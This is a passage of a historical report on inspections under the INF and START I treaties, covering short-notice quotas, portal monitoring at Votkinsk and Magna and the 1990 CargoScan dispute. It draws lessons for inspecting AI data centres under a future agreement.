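# Inspections after Elimination in the INF and START I Treaties, and Fixed-Term Inspection of Data Centres under an AI Agreement

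## The INF and START I treaties and their inspection periods

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 and the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) of 1991 committed the United States and the Soviet Union to cutting their missile forces. Under both treaties, each government sent inspectors to the other's territory to check the cuts. These inspections continued after the cuts were complete, for ten years under INF and eight under START I.

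Governments that agreed to close or limit data centres, the large computing sites where companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI), would face a similar problem, because an owner can put new chips in an emptied building. They might also want inspections to continue after one government had left the agreement, but the missile treaties are a much less useful guide to that.

### What the treaties banned and limited

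Under the INF Treaty, the *Treaty on Elimination of Intermediate-Range and Shorter-Range Missiles Between USA and USSR* (1987), each side had to destroy all its ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, along with their launchers and specialised equipment, and could never again possess, produce or flight-test any. The ban covered ballistic missiles, which coast along an arc for most of their flight, and cruise missiles, which fly on wings like an aircraft. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017), it applied to both nuclear and conventionally armed missiles. Wolfgang Richter explains in *Implementing the INF-Treaty* that the treaty had no rules for counting or dismantling warheads, beyond requiring that they be separated from the missiles before the missiles were destroyed.

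The dispute behind the INF Treaty began in 1977, when the Soviet Union started to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could hit targets throughout Europe. In 1979 NATO decided to station American missiles in Western Europe and to offer talks. According to the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988), with which President Reagan submitted the treaty to the Senate, Washington proposed in 1981 to abolish the longer-range missiles, Soviet negotiators walked out in 1983, and Moscow accepted the idea only in July 1987. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, for a total of 2,692, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001).

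START I covered long-range weapons and mostly capped their numbers. The *START I Treaty* allowed each side a total of 1,600 deployed intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers, with 6,000 warheads attributed to them. The negotiators assigned each existing missile type a fixed number of warheads, which counted towards the ceiling even if a particular missile carried fewer. Each side had to reduce its missiles and bombers to 2,100 after 36 months, 1,900 after 60 and 1,600 after 84, and then stay at or below 1,600.

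After the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, the United States told all 12 successor states that it considered them bound by the INF Treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed*. Four of them (Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine) took an active part in running it. The same four became parties to START I through the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992. According to *START I*, an overview by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, only Russia was to remain a nuclear power. The other three agreed to eliminate every weapon that START I counted, so for them it worked as an elimination treaty. Ukraine's politicians argued over the terms for more than two years, which helps to explain why a treaty signed in 1991 did not enter into force until December 1994.

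Seven countries that were not parties to the INF Treaty also had INF missiles on their soil. Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany hosted American missiles, and Czechoslovakia and East Germany hosted Soviet ones. Each country had to consent before foreign inspectors could visit.

### Why on-site inspection was new in 1987

American negotiators had been proposing on-site inspection to the Soviet Union for more than thirty years, according to *A New Treaty, A New Agency*, a chapter of an official history of the INF inspections. Few agreements had included it. The Stockholm Document of 1986 allowed teams of four officers to observe large military exercises in Europe, but its 35 signatories carried out only five such inspections in 1987. To check on weapons, the two superpowers relied on national technical means, the treaty term for a state's own satellites, ships, aircraft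 and ground radars, which collect evidence without anyone entering the other state's territory.

Roland Lajoie's account in *The INF Treaty* shows how abrupt the change was. Lajoie was the first director of the On-Site Inspection Agency, the Pentagon body that ran the American inspections, and had earlier served as an army attaché in Moscow. In August 1988 he led a team to the Soviet missile range at Kapustin Yar to watch the destruction of an SS-20. When it began to rain, several inspectors climbed inside the missile's canister to keep dry. Lajoie remarked that four years earlier he would have been in serious trouble for coming within 100 miles of the place.

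Inspectors' access was still limited. Lajoie stressed that his teams could go only to sites on an agreed list and could look only for the systems that the treaty covered. These limits were due in large part to American caution. The White House told the Senate that the United States itself had insisted on keeping inspectors out of missile production plants, for national security reasons. An American right to inspect anywhere in the Soviet Union at any time would have given Soviet inspectors the same right in the United States.

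### The timeline

The INF Treaty's ban had no end date, but the right to inspect ran for 13 years from entry into force. The declared missiles were eliminated within three years, so inspections continued for ten years after none remained. START I lasted 15 years, with seven for making the reductions and eight for staying within the ceilings.

| | INF Treaty | START I |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | 8 December 1987 | 31 July 1991 |
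| Entry into force | 1 June 1988 | 5 December 1994 |
| Deadline for the cuts | Three years after entry into force | Seven years after entry into force |
| Completion of the cuts | 12 May 1991 | 5 December 2001 |
| End of inspections | 31 May 2001 | 5 December 2009 |
| End of the treaty | 2 August 2019 | 5 December 2009 |

The Soviet Union destroyed its last SS-20 missile on 12 May 1991. The United States had destroyed its last Pershing II, the American ballistic missile in Europe, six days earlier, according to the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994). When the START I reductions ended in December 2001, Russia declared 1,136 deployed missiles and bombers and 5,518 warheads, well inside the treaty's limits. START I allowed five-year extensions, but the parties let it expire in 2009 because they were already negotiating a replacement.

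After May 2001 the INF Treaty stayed in force for 18 years with no inspections of its own. The governments still had their satellites, and any party could call a meeting of the Special Verification Commission, the treaty's forum for compliance questions. American inspectors remained at one Russian missile plant until 2009, but under START I.

Published totals for the INF inspections disagree. The State Department credited the United States with 851 over the 13 years and the Soviet Union and its successors with 540, and Disarmament Diplomacy's *INF Treaty Inspection Regime Successfully Concluded* (2001) repeated those figures. Steven Steiner, the American representative on the Special Verification Commission, gave 540 for the United States and 311 for the other side in a speech that appears in International Information Programs' *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001).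 Steiner's numbers are almost certainly right. They add up to 851, so somebody probably mistook the total for the American share. They also fit the On-Site Inspection Agency's table, which lists 459 American inspections by June 1994, excluding permanent monitoring at the missile plant, since the treaty allowed only about 80 more after that.

### How a missile base passed through the INF Treaty

Under the INF Treaty, a base started as a declared facility, meaning a site listed, with coordinates and a diagram, in the data that the two governments exchanged. The Soviet side had 133 of these and the American side had 31. During the treaty's first 90 days, inspectors visited them to compare the missiles and launchers present with the numbers on the list.

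The owner then sent the missiles away to be eliminated, which meant destroying them by an agreed method in front of the other side's inspectors. Lajoie described the American procedure, in which the army bolted each Pershing motor to a stand, burned off the fuel, crushed the casing and buried the remains, while the air force drained its cruise missiles and sawed them in half. Bases also had to be eliminated, and a base counted as eliminated once the missiles and their equipment had left, the owner had demolished the special structures, and all missile-related work had stopped. The other side had 60 days to send a team to confirm this.

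From then on the base was a formerly declared facility. It could no longer lawfully hold the banned missiles, but it was still open to a quota inspection, a short-notice visit that counted against a fixed yearly number. *INF Short-Notice Inspections*, another chapter of the official history, describes the routine. A team of ten flew to an agreed point of entry and only there named the site it wanted to see. The host had nine hours to get the team to the gate, and the inspection lasted 24 hours. The host could not know the destination in advance, so any listed base might be inspected on any visit. Lajoie's inspectors could even return to a closed site in Czechoslovakia that he said was reportedly going to become a sanatorium.

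Missile plants came under a separate arrangement called continuous portal monitoring. Each side could keep up to 30 resident inspectors outside one of the other's plants, at Votkinsk in Russia and at Magna in Utah. The inspectors worked 24 hours a day checking what left through the gates, but did not enter the production halls.

Anything not on the list could be monitored only by national technical means. The treaty helped by barring each side from interfering with the other's satellites or hiding things from them. For up to three years, either side could also ask the other, six times a year, to open the garage roofs at a base for permitted long-range mobile missiles and park the missiles in the open. Inspectors had no right to enter bases for the SS-25, a permitted Soviet missile, but these displays let American analysts use satellite images to check that no SS-20s were hidden there.

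### Why inspect after elimination

An inspector who watches a missile burn knows that it is gone, but not whether the owner is building another or whether the base it came from will still be empty next year. Both questions were still unresolved in 1991. Votkinsk, which had assembled the SS-20, continued to assemble the SS-25, whose first stage looked much the same from outside. The Soviet Union could also convert old SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases if it gave notice. Lawful missile work would therefore continue at the places where cheating would have been easiest.

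A week after the INF Treaty was signed, Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, said in a speech that the United States would visit former sites at short notice "to make sure no missiles secretly return" and would watch the output of the plant where the Soviet Union could most readily build new ones. The speech is included in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988). The visits to former sites were called quota inspections, and the watch on the plant was called portal monitoring.

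The inspections could not find a missile that the Soviet Union had never declared. Nitze conceded that some might stay hidden, but he argued that a hidden force would be of little military use because the Soviet Union could not test the missiles, train crews or maintain bases for them without the United States noticing. Not everyone in Washington accepted this. According to a February 1988 newspaper report in the same CIA file, senior Pentagon officials disagreed about the true number of SS-20s, and one camp thought the treaty would leave Moscow with a substantial secret force. Ten more years of visits to listed sites could not settle that argument, but they had the narrower benefit of denying a secret force the use of the old bases and the plant at Votkinsk.

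Inspectors had a harder task after the cuts under START I than under INF, because START I still allowed thousands of the weapons. Finding a single banned missile anywhere would have proved an INF violation, but a missile at a base showed little under START I until it was compared with the declared totals. Nitze had already said in 1987 that START would need wider inspection rights than INF because it would limit weapons rather than ban them.

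### Inspections after elimination and inspections after withdrawal

All of these later visits were post-elimination inspections, made after the cuts were complete but while the treaty was still in force and the inspected state was still a party to it. Neither treaty provides an example of post-withdrawal inspections, which a state would have to accept after leaving the agreement.

Article XV of the *Treaty on Elimination of Intermediate-Range and Shorter-Range Missiles Between USA and USSR* let either side withdraw on six months' notice if it named the extraordinary events that had jeopardized its supreme interests. The INF Treaty had no survival clause, a provision that keeps chosen duties binding on a state after it withdraws, so no inspection right continued after a withdrawal.

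In practice, no party cut inspections short by withdrawing from either treaty. The United States gave notice on 2 February 2019 that it would withdraw from the INF Treaty, citing Russian violations, and the treaty lapsed six months later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. INF inspections had ended more than 17 years earlier. No party withdrew from START I before it expired.

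## How the INF Treaty set and reduced inspection quotas over thirteen years

Article XI of the INF Treaty gave each side the right to several types of inspection, most of which ended once the missiles and their bases were eliminated. Only two types had a fixed term of 13 years: short-notice inspections of listed sites (paragraph 5) and continuous monitoring at missile plants (paragraph 6). Paragraph 5 also capped short-notice inspections at 20 a year at first, then 15, and finally 10.

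### Inspections that ended with elimination

Paragraph 3 provided for baseline inspections, the first visits to declared sites. These could start 30 days after entry into force and covered every listed site except the missile plants, according to the treaty text in the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*. The first American team went to an SS-20 base at Rechitsa on 1 July 1988, and 50 Soviet inspectors landed in California the same day, according to the State Department's 2001 fact sheet.

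Paragraph 4 covered close-out inspections, which confirmed that a site had closed. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, Harahan's official history of the American inspections, describes one at Hranice in Czechoslovakia in July 1988. The Soviet army had withdrawn its SS-12 missiles from the base that March. The American team went through the barracks, vehicle pool and training area, checked vehicles at random, and then drove to one of the former combat positions to confirm that it was empty too.

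Paragraph 7 dealt with the destruction of the missiles and was the only paragraph that obliged a side to inspect rather than just allowing it to. Because the work was heavier, a team could have 20 members instead of the usual ten. Paragraph 8 covered items that left the count in other ways, such as training missiles, missiles lost in accidents and the 15 missiles that each side could put on museum display. Inspectors could confirm the result in these cases without having watched the process.

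One team often did several of these jobs on a single trip. Between August and October 1988, a team led by Nicholas Troyan, an American army officer, spent about two weeks watching the destruction of SS-12s at Saryozek in Kazakhstan. It spent about another two weeks at Kansk in Siberia, where the Soviet army was destroying SS-20s by launching them, and then flew east to close out an SS-12 base near the Pacific. According to Harahan, the team travelled more than 37,000 kilometres in five weeks. That autumn the United States had almost 100 inspectors in the Soviet Union.

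Baseline inspections ended in August 1988 and elimination inspections in May 1991. Close-out inspections continued into the summer of 1991 because both governments did not close some sites until the last weeks. The United States, which had concentrated its missiles at a few large bases, closed 21 of its 31 sites in the final six months. After the close-outs, only short-notice visits and monitoring at the missile plants remained.

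### The falling quota

Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. The first reduction came at the start of June 1991, just as the deadline for destroying the last missile passed. About two-thirds of the inspections allowed, 125 of the 185, were therefore for the ten years after elimination.

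The treaty was ambiguous about when a quota year began. Paragraph 5 set the quota "per calendar year", but the treaty had entered into force on 1 June, so its first three years touched four calendar years. Under a literal reading, a government might have claimed another 20 visits in January 1991, making 80 before the elimination deadline instead of 60. In practice both sides counted years from June to May. The On-Site Inspection Agency described the quota as 15 visits per "treaty year" until May 1996 and ten after that, and Harahan records that each side made exactly 60 visits in the first three years.

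Paragraph 5 also barred each side from using more than half of its yearly quota in any one basing country, meaning an allied country that had hosted the missiles. In the last five years, for example, Soviet or Russian inspectors could make at most five of their ten annual visits in Germany. The limit did not apply to visits within the United States or the Soviet Union. Paragraph 5 did not let either side save unused visits for a later year.

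Both sides had the same quotas, but inspections covered a smaller share of Soviet sites because there were about 130 of them, compared with 31 American sites. Suppose a government had hidden missiles at one old base throughout the last five years, and the other side had made its 50 visits to sites picked at random. The chance of at least one visit reaching that base would have been roughly one in three if the base was Soviet and four in five if it was American.

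A quota of ten was a weak check on any one site, but a single base could hold only a small force. The quota was a fairly strong check on a large-scale return to the old bases. If the Soviet Union had used five of them, American inspectors would have had about an 86 per cent chance of visiting at least one. The inspectors could also improve on random choice by going where satellite pictures looked odd.

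### Former bases and the sites left out

Paragraph 5(a) covered sites that were still active, where inspectors compared the missiles and equipment present with the declared numbers. Paragraph 5(b) covered bases and support facilities that the owner had eliminated. A site moved from 5(a) to 5(b) once it counted as eliminated. By the end of summer 1991 every site had moved, so all later visits relied on 5(b). Without 5(b), a government could have ended inspectors' access to a base by closing it.

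Support facilities included storage depots, repair shops, training sites, test ranges, the factories that had built launchers, and the sites where the two armies had destroyed their missiles. The destruction sites had been exempt from short-notice inspections while the work was going on, because inspectors were already there, but 5(b) allowed these inspections after the sites closed.

Missile factories were exempt throughout, even after they had stopped making the banned types. Harahan notes that the Soviet Union declared three missile production plants, all closed to ordinary inspection. The treaty's only on-site check on missile production was monitoring at the gates of one plant on each side. Launcher factories were not exempt, and in August 1988 a Soviet team inspected the Martin Marietta plant at Middle River, Maryland, which had once built Pershing launchers and still had more than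 4,000 employees.

Research launch sites were also exempt from inspection. Each side could keep up to 35 fixed launchers at listed sites for booster rockets used to test other objects, such as experimental payloads. Some of these boosters might otherwise have counted as banned missiles, so the treaty required that their stages differ from those of the eliminated missiles and that the launchers stand above ground. Each side also had to give ten days' notice of a launch. The other side had to check these conditions by satellite.

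Inspectors also had no right to enter undeclared places, even ones they suspected. At a listed site, they could inspect only the area inside the boundary on the agreed site diagram and anything else shown on that diagram.

### A short-notice inspection from start to finish

The Protocol on Inspection, an annex to the treaty, set out the inspection procedure. Suppose the United States wanted to check the former SS-20 base at Postavy, in what is now Belarus, in the autumn of 1991. It first had to notify Moscow through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, a direct message link between the two governments, at least 16 hours before its team landed. The notice gave the airport, the arrival time, the inspectors' names and when they would name their destination.

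The Soviet government had vetted the inspectors in advance, so it could not delay the visit by vetting them on arrival. Each government kept a list of up to 200 approved inspectors for these visits, with visas valid for at least two years. At the airport, Soviet escorts examined the team's equipment to make sure it had no use beyond the inspection, such as spying.

Between four and 24 hours after landing, the team leader named Postavy and gave its coordinates. From then, the Soviet side had one hour to freeze the site, so that no missile, launcher or related equipment could leave, and nine hours to get the inspectors there. No inspector was present to enforce the freeze, and a government willing to cheat could have ignored it. But it would have had to move missiles and large vehicles out in a few hours, and a satellite might have detected them.

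The nine-hour limit was also demanding for the host, and both governments set aside aircraft for these visits because neither could have met it by road or rail. If the host delivered a team late, the inspecting side could cancel the visit without it counting against the quota, so the host could not use up the other side's inspections by causing delays.

At the base, the inspectors received a briefing of up to an hour and then had 24 hours to inspect. They could extend the inspection by eight hours if the escorts agreed, but Harahan reports that no team did so in the first three years. At least two members of each team spoke the host's language. The team could split into groups of two or more, so some inspectors could watch the exits and search departing vehicles while the others went through the buildings.

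Inspectors could look inside any building, vehicle or container big enough to hold one of the banned items. At Soviet sites, the items used to set the size threshold included the first stage of the SS-12, which was about 4.4 metres long. If a room or crate was too small for any of the listed items, inspectors could measure it from outside but not enter or open it. Because missiles are large, this rule gave the host a simple and effective way to protect unrelated secrets.

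Inspectors carried tape measures, a plumb line, portable scales, torches, a compass and two Polaroid cameras. They did their own measuring at active bases, but at a former base such as Postavy, the host took the measurements at their request. The host also had to prove that any large covered object was not a banned missile, by lifting part of the cover, weighing the object or using another method that satisfied the team. The rule for former bases was probably stricter because by then a base might house forces that had nothing to do with the treaty.

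If something puzzled the inspectors, they asked the escorts to explain it. If the explanation did not satisfy the inspectors, the escorts photographed the object with the inspection team's instant camera and made one print for each side. The inspectors then included the question, the explanation and the photograph in their report. The two governments, not the inspectors, decided whether the host had broken the treaty, and they could take the matter to the Special Verification Commission.

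The team leader had to hand over a factual report in English and Russian within two hours after the inspection ended. The host could add comments, both sides signed, and each kept a copy. The team then had to return to the airport and leave the country within 24 hours. Unlike Troyan's team in 1988, it could not go on to another site, so each visit under the quota needed a separate trip.

According to the State Department, the memorandum containing the detailed procedures had 16 amendments by May 2001, all to clarify particular inspection arrangements.

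### Checking for SS-20s at converted bases

The hardest cases were the old SS-20 bases that the Soviet Union had converted for the permitted SS-25. These bases remained open to short-notice inspections because they had once held banned missiles. But the SS-25 travelled in a sealed canister, and American negotiators feared that a canister might contain an SS-20.

The two sides agreed to tell the SS-20 and SS-25 apart by their warheads. An SS-20 carried three and an SS-25 carried one, and nuclear warheads give off neutrons that a detector can pick up through the canister wall. In the summer of 1989, an American team visited one base of each type and recorded the neutron pattern from each missile as a benchmark. At later inspections, a team measured the neutrons outside a canister and compared the reading with the benchmark. If the two differed by more than 50 per cent, the Soviet side had to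 open the canister for inspection. Even when all the readings matched, the team could pick one canister at random and have it opened.

Inspectors could use this method to confirm that a missile was not an SS-20 without learning much about the SS-25. It depended on a physical difference that the Soviet Union could not easily disguise, and on the benchmark visit, for which Moscow had to give inspectors access to working missiles of both types.

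### How many inspections took place

The On-Site Inspection Agency published a breakdown in June 1994, three years after the last missile was destroyed. The figures exclude monitoring at the missile plants.

| Type of inspection | When it ended | By the United States | By the Soviet Union and its successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | August 1988 | 117 | 34 |
| Elimination | May 1991 | 137 | 109 |
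| Close-out | Summer 1991 | 100 | 27 |
| Short-notice, up to June 1994 | May 2001 | 105 | 105 |
| Total | | 459 | 275 |

Harahan gives higher totals for close-outs, 133 and 31, partly because he includes baseline visits to sites that were already empty. Both sides had made all 105 short-notice visits that the quota allowed, 60 in the first three years and 45 in the next three.

Steiner's figures of 540 American inspections and 311 by the other parties remain the best available for the full 13 years. Meier (2018), in *European Security and the Future of the INF Treaty*, supports them, citing a 2001 study by Edward Ifft for a combined total of 851, with 60 per cent conducted by the United States. The larger total of 1,391 in *Disarmament Diplomacy* almost certainly counts the American inspections twice.

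Russia's totals are well above Steiner's. In May 2001 Major General Sergei Burutin of the Russian defence ministry gave totals of 440 Russian and 770 American inspections, according to Interfax's *RF, US Military Observers Hold Last Rotation Under INF Treaty* (2001). He may have included some of the monitoring at the missile plants, since Interfax described the Russian inspections as taking place at plants that had made the missiles. The On-Site Inspection Agency listed another 290 American entries for continuous monitoring by 1994, and including them would raise its total from 459 to 749. Interfax gave no breakdown, so the two counts cannot be reconciled. Steiner's is the better one to use because it fits the American table.

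Most of the inspections came early. When the last SS-20s were destroyed in May 1991, the head of the On-Site Inspection Agency said that American teams had made more than 400 inspections and Soviet teams more than 230. That leaves roughly 125 American inspections for the next ten years, almost exactly the quota.

Russia and its partners appear to have used much less of their quota towards the end. They had made 275 inspections by June 1994 and had 80 short-notice visits left, but Steiner's total of 311 implies only 36 more. If both counts are right, they left more than half of their remaining visits unused. Steiner did not mention or explain this. Cost may have been a reason, and Moscow may also have seen little point in returning to a few American bases it had already inspected several times.

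### What inspectors found after 1991

After the Soviet Union collapsed, six of the new states had sites on their territory, according to the State Department, although Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan had only one each and took no part in inspecting American sites. The parties added airports in Minsk, Kiev and Almaty as entry points, and inspections continued without a break.

Inspectors counted missiles and watched their destruction in the early years, but after 1991 they mostly confirmed that no missiles had returned. At the end of 1988, Lajoie had already told a Latvian reporter that American teams would "probably be back, but infrequently", because the missiles would be gone and the bases empty.

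The official American summaries of 1996 and 2001 mention no banned missile at any former base. The On-Site Inspection Agency said the visits helped maintain confidence that both sides were complying, and Steiner called the treaty a resounding success when the last inspections ended in May 2001. Outsiders have little other evidence, because the protocol barred inspectors from disclosing their findings without their government's permission.

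A record of no violations at the old bases is good evidence that neither side brought a large missile force back to them, but weaker evidence about any single base, which might have gone years without an inspection.

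## Continuous monitoring at the Votkinsk and Magna missile plants

The INF Treaty put resident inspectors at missile plants because the Soviet plant at Votkinsk could still legally make the SS-25, which looked very much like the banned SS-20. Votkinsk was a city of 100,000 people, closed to outsiders and about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow. The Soviet team went to Magna, a small industrial town near Salt Lake City.

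### A permitted missile that could hide a banned one

Article VI(1) also banned production of the missiles' stages, the rocket sections that burn one after another in flight. As an exception, Article VI(2) in NTI's *INF Treaty Text* (1987) let a side build a permitted ground-launched ballistic missile with one stage "outwardly similar to, but not interchangeable with" a stage of a banned missile, as long as none of its other stages resembled those of a banned missile.

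The Soviet Union needed this exception for the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty permitted. According to Harahan, Soviet negotiators declared during the talks that they would continue to produce it. The SS-25's first stage was similar to the SS-20's, its canister was about the same size and weight, and it left the factory in much the same kind of railcar.

The clearest differences were inside the canister. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and the SS-25's second stage was 20 centimetres longer (3.07 metres, compared with 2.87). Article VI(2) preserved that difference in length, because it allowed the two missiles to look alike in only one stage.

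To a satellite, an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister would have looked like a lawful delivery. The neutron test that American teams used at converted SS-20 bases could not help at the factory either, because it depended on the warheads. Missiles left Votkinsk without them, as Justin Lifflander, a former American inspector there, explains in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile*. To tell the missiles apart, inspectors had to stand at the gate and look inside the canisters.

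### Which plants qualified, and for how long

Article XI(6) set out two ways for a plant to qualify for continuous monitoring. Subparagraph (a) covered any plant where the other side carried out final assembly of a ground-launched ballistic missile with a stage that looked like a stage of a banned solid-fuel missile. Votkinsk qualified because of the SS-25. Since the subparagraph defined plants by what they did rather than where they were, the United States could presumably have monitored the new plant if the Soviet Union had moved SS-25 assembly elsewhere.

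The United States had no plant of this kind, so subparagraph (b) instead allowed monitoring at the gates of an agreed plant that had formerly produced one of the banned ballistic missiles. The treaty named Hercules Plant Number 1 at Magna, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II from 1982 until June 1987.

The two posts were therefore equal in form, but the one at Votkinsk could reveal more. American inspectors there watched a factory that was still making missiles much like the banned ones, while Soviet inspectors at Magna watched a plant that made other rocket motors and had stopped making Pershing motors a year before the treaty entered into force. Harahan says the United States offered Magna for the sake of reciprocity. Reciprocity also complicated daily life at the posts, because how one side treated the foreign inspectors living at its plant influenced how the other side treated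 those at its own.

The right to monitor the plants could last at most thirteen years. After the treaty's second year, it would lapse if neither side carried out the relevant kind of assembly for 12 consecutive months. Both posts could therefore have closed as early as June 1991, just after the last missiles were destroyed. Because only the Soviet Union was assembling such a missile, the Soviet inspectors' right to stay in Utah depended on their own country's production at Votkinsk. The Soviet Union could have ended American monitoring by halting assembly for a year, but it would have lost that year's output of SS-25s and its own post at Magna.

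If assembly restarted, the right revived, and the host had six months to enable the other side to install a permanent monitoring system. This rule was a weak point. Article IX, which listed the notices each side owed the other, did not require one for restarting assembly. The other side might have had to spot the restart by satellite, and missiles could have been leaving the plant for some months before the permanent equipment was working. The rule never applied, because both posts stayed open for the full 13 years.

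### The work at the gate

The first teams arrived on 2 July 1988. Colonel Douglas Englund led 24 Americans at Votkinsk, and Colonel Anatoly Samarin led a Soviet team of about the same size at Magna. Samarin's team waited until 5 July to start work, out of respect for the 4 July holiday. Up to 23 of the 30 residents allowed at Votkinsk worked for a contractor, Hughes Technical Services. They included engineers, linguists and cooks.

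The Protocol on Inspection (published online by the Federation of American Scientists) made the plants easier to monitor by limiting their exits. Any cargo big enough to be a banned missile had to leave through a single portal. A plant could have at most two other exits, which the inspecting side could fit with sensors. Aircraft could land inside the perimeter only in an emergency.

The host had to declare any shipment that was large and heavy enough to contain a banned missile, or the longest stage of one, before it reached the portal. What happened next depended on the vehicle and the declaration:

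- If a vehicle was too small or too light to hold such a missile or stage, it could leave without further inspection.
- If a vehicle was big enough but the host said it held no missile, the host had to prove that nothing inside was a banned missile or its longest stage.
- If the host declared a missile, the inspectors could weigh and measure the canister and make an image of its contents. Eight times a year they could also have a canister opened. The missile stayed inside while they measured its stages and checked that no more than one resembled a stage of a banned missile.

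Article VII(10) also counted any canister of the type used to launch a banned intermediate-range missile as a complete missile, unless the owner proved to the other side that it did not contain one.

Each year's openings were counted from 1 June, the anniversary of the treaty's entry into force. An agreed understanding, in another document from the Federation of American Scientists, defined "calendar year" as 12 months starting at entry into force. The definition also applied to the short-notice quota, so the practice of counting those visits from June to May had a written basis.

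Opening eight canisters a year could deter large-scale cheating, but it could not check every missile. Suppose 40 missiles left Votkinsk in a year and one was an SS-20. Inspectors who opened eight canisters at random would have had a one in five chance of finding it. If five of the 40 were SS-20s, the chance of finding at least one would have been about 70 per cent. An imaging machine could check all 40, which is why the United States cared so much about having one.

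At Votkinsk, the American compound covered about one hectare, about 45 metres from the plant's main exit and beside the road and railway line. From the first day, inspectors patrolled the 4.7-kilometre perimeter and checked every vehicle that left. In the early months, each shift had a duty officer and three inspectors. By June 1989 the inspectors had traffic lights, barriers, closed-circuit television and infrared sensors that recorded the outline of passing trucks and railcars. The team leader gave the Soviet escorts a report within three days of the end of each month, listing the number of missile-carrying vehicles that had left and any measurements taken.

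Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who joined the team in 1991, described the residents' life in a letter that the Federation of American Scientists published. Everyone worked 12-hour shifts in a small metal building, day and night, all year. Residents had to ask 24 hours ahead to leave the compound, and the Russians often refused. The protocol allowed leisure trips of up to 50 kilometres, but only with the escorts' permission.

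The Magna plant had more ordinary traffic, with 400 to 500 vehicles entering and leaving each week. The Hercules company built a double fence about three kilometres long around the 75-hectare site. Soviet inspectors walked the fence and checked large cargo with a tape measure and a fixed rod, looking for anything longer than 3.68 metres and wider than 1.02 metres, the dimensions of the Pershing II's first stage. In December 1989 the two sides reduced the length threshold to 3.25 metres.

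| | Votkinsk | Magna |
|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors | American | Soviet, later Russian |
| Why the plant qualified | It assembled the SS-25 | It had made Pershing II motors |
| Banned item of most concern | SS-20 | First stage of the Pershing II |
| Key measurement | Length of the second stage: 2.87 m for an SS-20, 3.07 m for an SS-25 | Length of 3.68 m (3.25 m from December 1989) and diameter of 1.02 m |
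| Imaging equipment | X-ray system, in use from March 1990 | None, by Soviet choice |

The size rule let inspectors at both plants ignore most of the traffic. It would be far less useful at a data centre's gate, because a person can carry AI chips out by hand.

### The CargoScan dispute of 1990

The American imaging machine was a large X-ray system sold as CargoScan. A cable pulled the railcar through a shielded building, and the X-ray image let inspectors measure the length and diameter of the missile's second stage without opening the canister.

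CargoScan was behind schedule in June 1989, a year after the inspectors arrived. Soviet engineers had not finished its building, and Soviet officials had not approved its technical documents. The two governments settled its requirements in a Memorandum of Agreement on 21 December 1989, and the X-ray source was in place by the end of January 1990. Until then, the Americans had relied on eight canister openings a year and on external measurements of the canisters, which could not reliably distinguish the two missiles. According to Lifflander, Senator Jesse Helms and other opponents of the treaty in Washington were using the delay as evidence that nobody could verify the treaty.

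In February 1990 the Americans declared CargoScan ready, but Soviet officials disagreed. According to Harahan, their objections concerned the storage of data on magnetic tape, the joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. Lifflander says they worried that such a powerful X-ray might affect the SS-25's solid fuel and reveal details of its design. The Americans feared that without the scans an SS-20 might leave the plant in an SS-25 canister. Both sides' concerns were reasonable. The SS-25 was one of the Soviet Union's most modern missiles, and an X-ray image could easily show more than the two measurements the treaty called for.

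On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the plant. The inspectors measured the canister by hand, and the lights failed briefly while they were inside the railcar. The American site commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, then asked for a scan. The Soviet side refused to move the railcar into the CargoScan building. The two sides agreed to park it in another building in the American compound while their governments discussed what to do.

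It stayed there for eight days under joint guard. Two *Washington Post* columnists wrote that Soviet guards had drawn pistols on the American technicians. Lifflander, who was there, says the guards carried rifles and never pointed them at anyone. He remembers the guards putting their rifles on the floor while he and the others threw a foam football around. The plant's managers were worried about the Soviet defence ministry's fines for late deliveries. They told the Americans the fines had reached $27,000 and asked, only half joking, whether they would help pay them.

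On the evening of 9 March, plant officials announced that the railcar would leave at once and that others would follow without being scanned. Peterson declared that the Soviet side had denied the United States its treaty right to image the missile. He had photographs taken and asked the Soviet side to open the canister, which it did. Using torches, the inspectors saw three stages, as expected in an SS-25. The railcar then left. Two more missile railcars left the same day after inspectors checked them by hand, but without a scan.

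James Baker, the American secretary of state, protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. The two governments then sent experts to Votkinsk, led by George Look from the Pentagon and Lev Kokurin from the Soviet defence industry. After five days they agreed on changes to the equipment and procedures that met the Soviet concerns and still let CargoScan do what the December agreement allowed. By the end of March, CargoScan was scanning missile railcars leaving the plant.

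According to Lifflander, the American side classed the incident as an "ambiguity" rather than a violation, despite Peterson's protest at the gate. The milder word probably made the incident easier to settle. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), concludes that the outcome of compliance disputes under the INF Treaty and other treaties often depended more on politics than on technique. It adds that technical solutions work best when both sides want to avoid a political dispute. Both governments clearly wanted to avoid one in March 1990.

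The right to open canisters also helped, because it gave the inspectors another way to check the disputed missile. It did not resolve the dispute over the next two railcars, which left the plant after only the manual checks.

### What the inspectors could and could not establish

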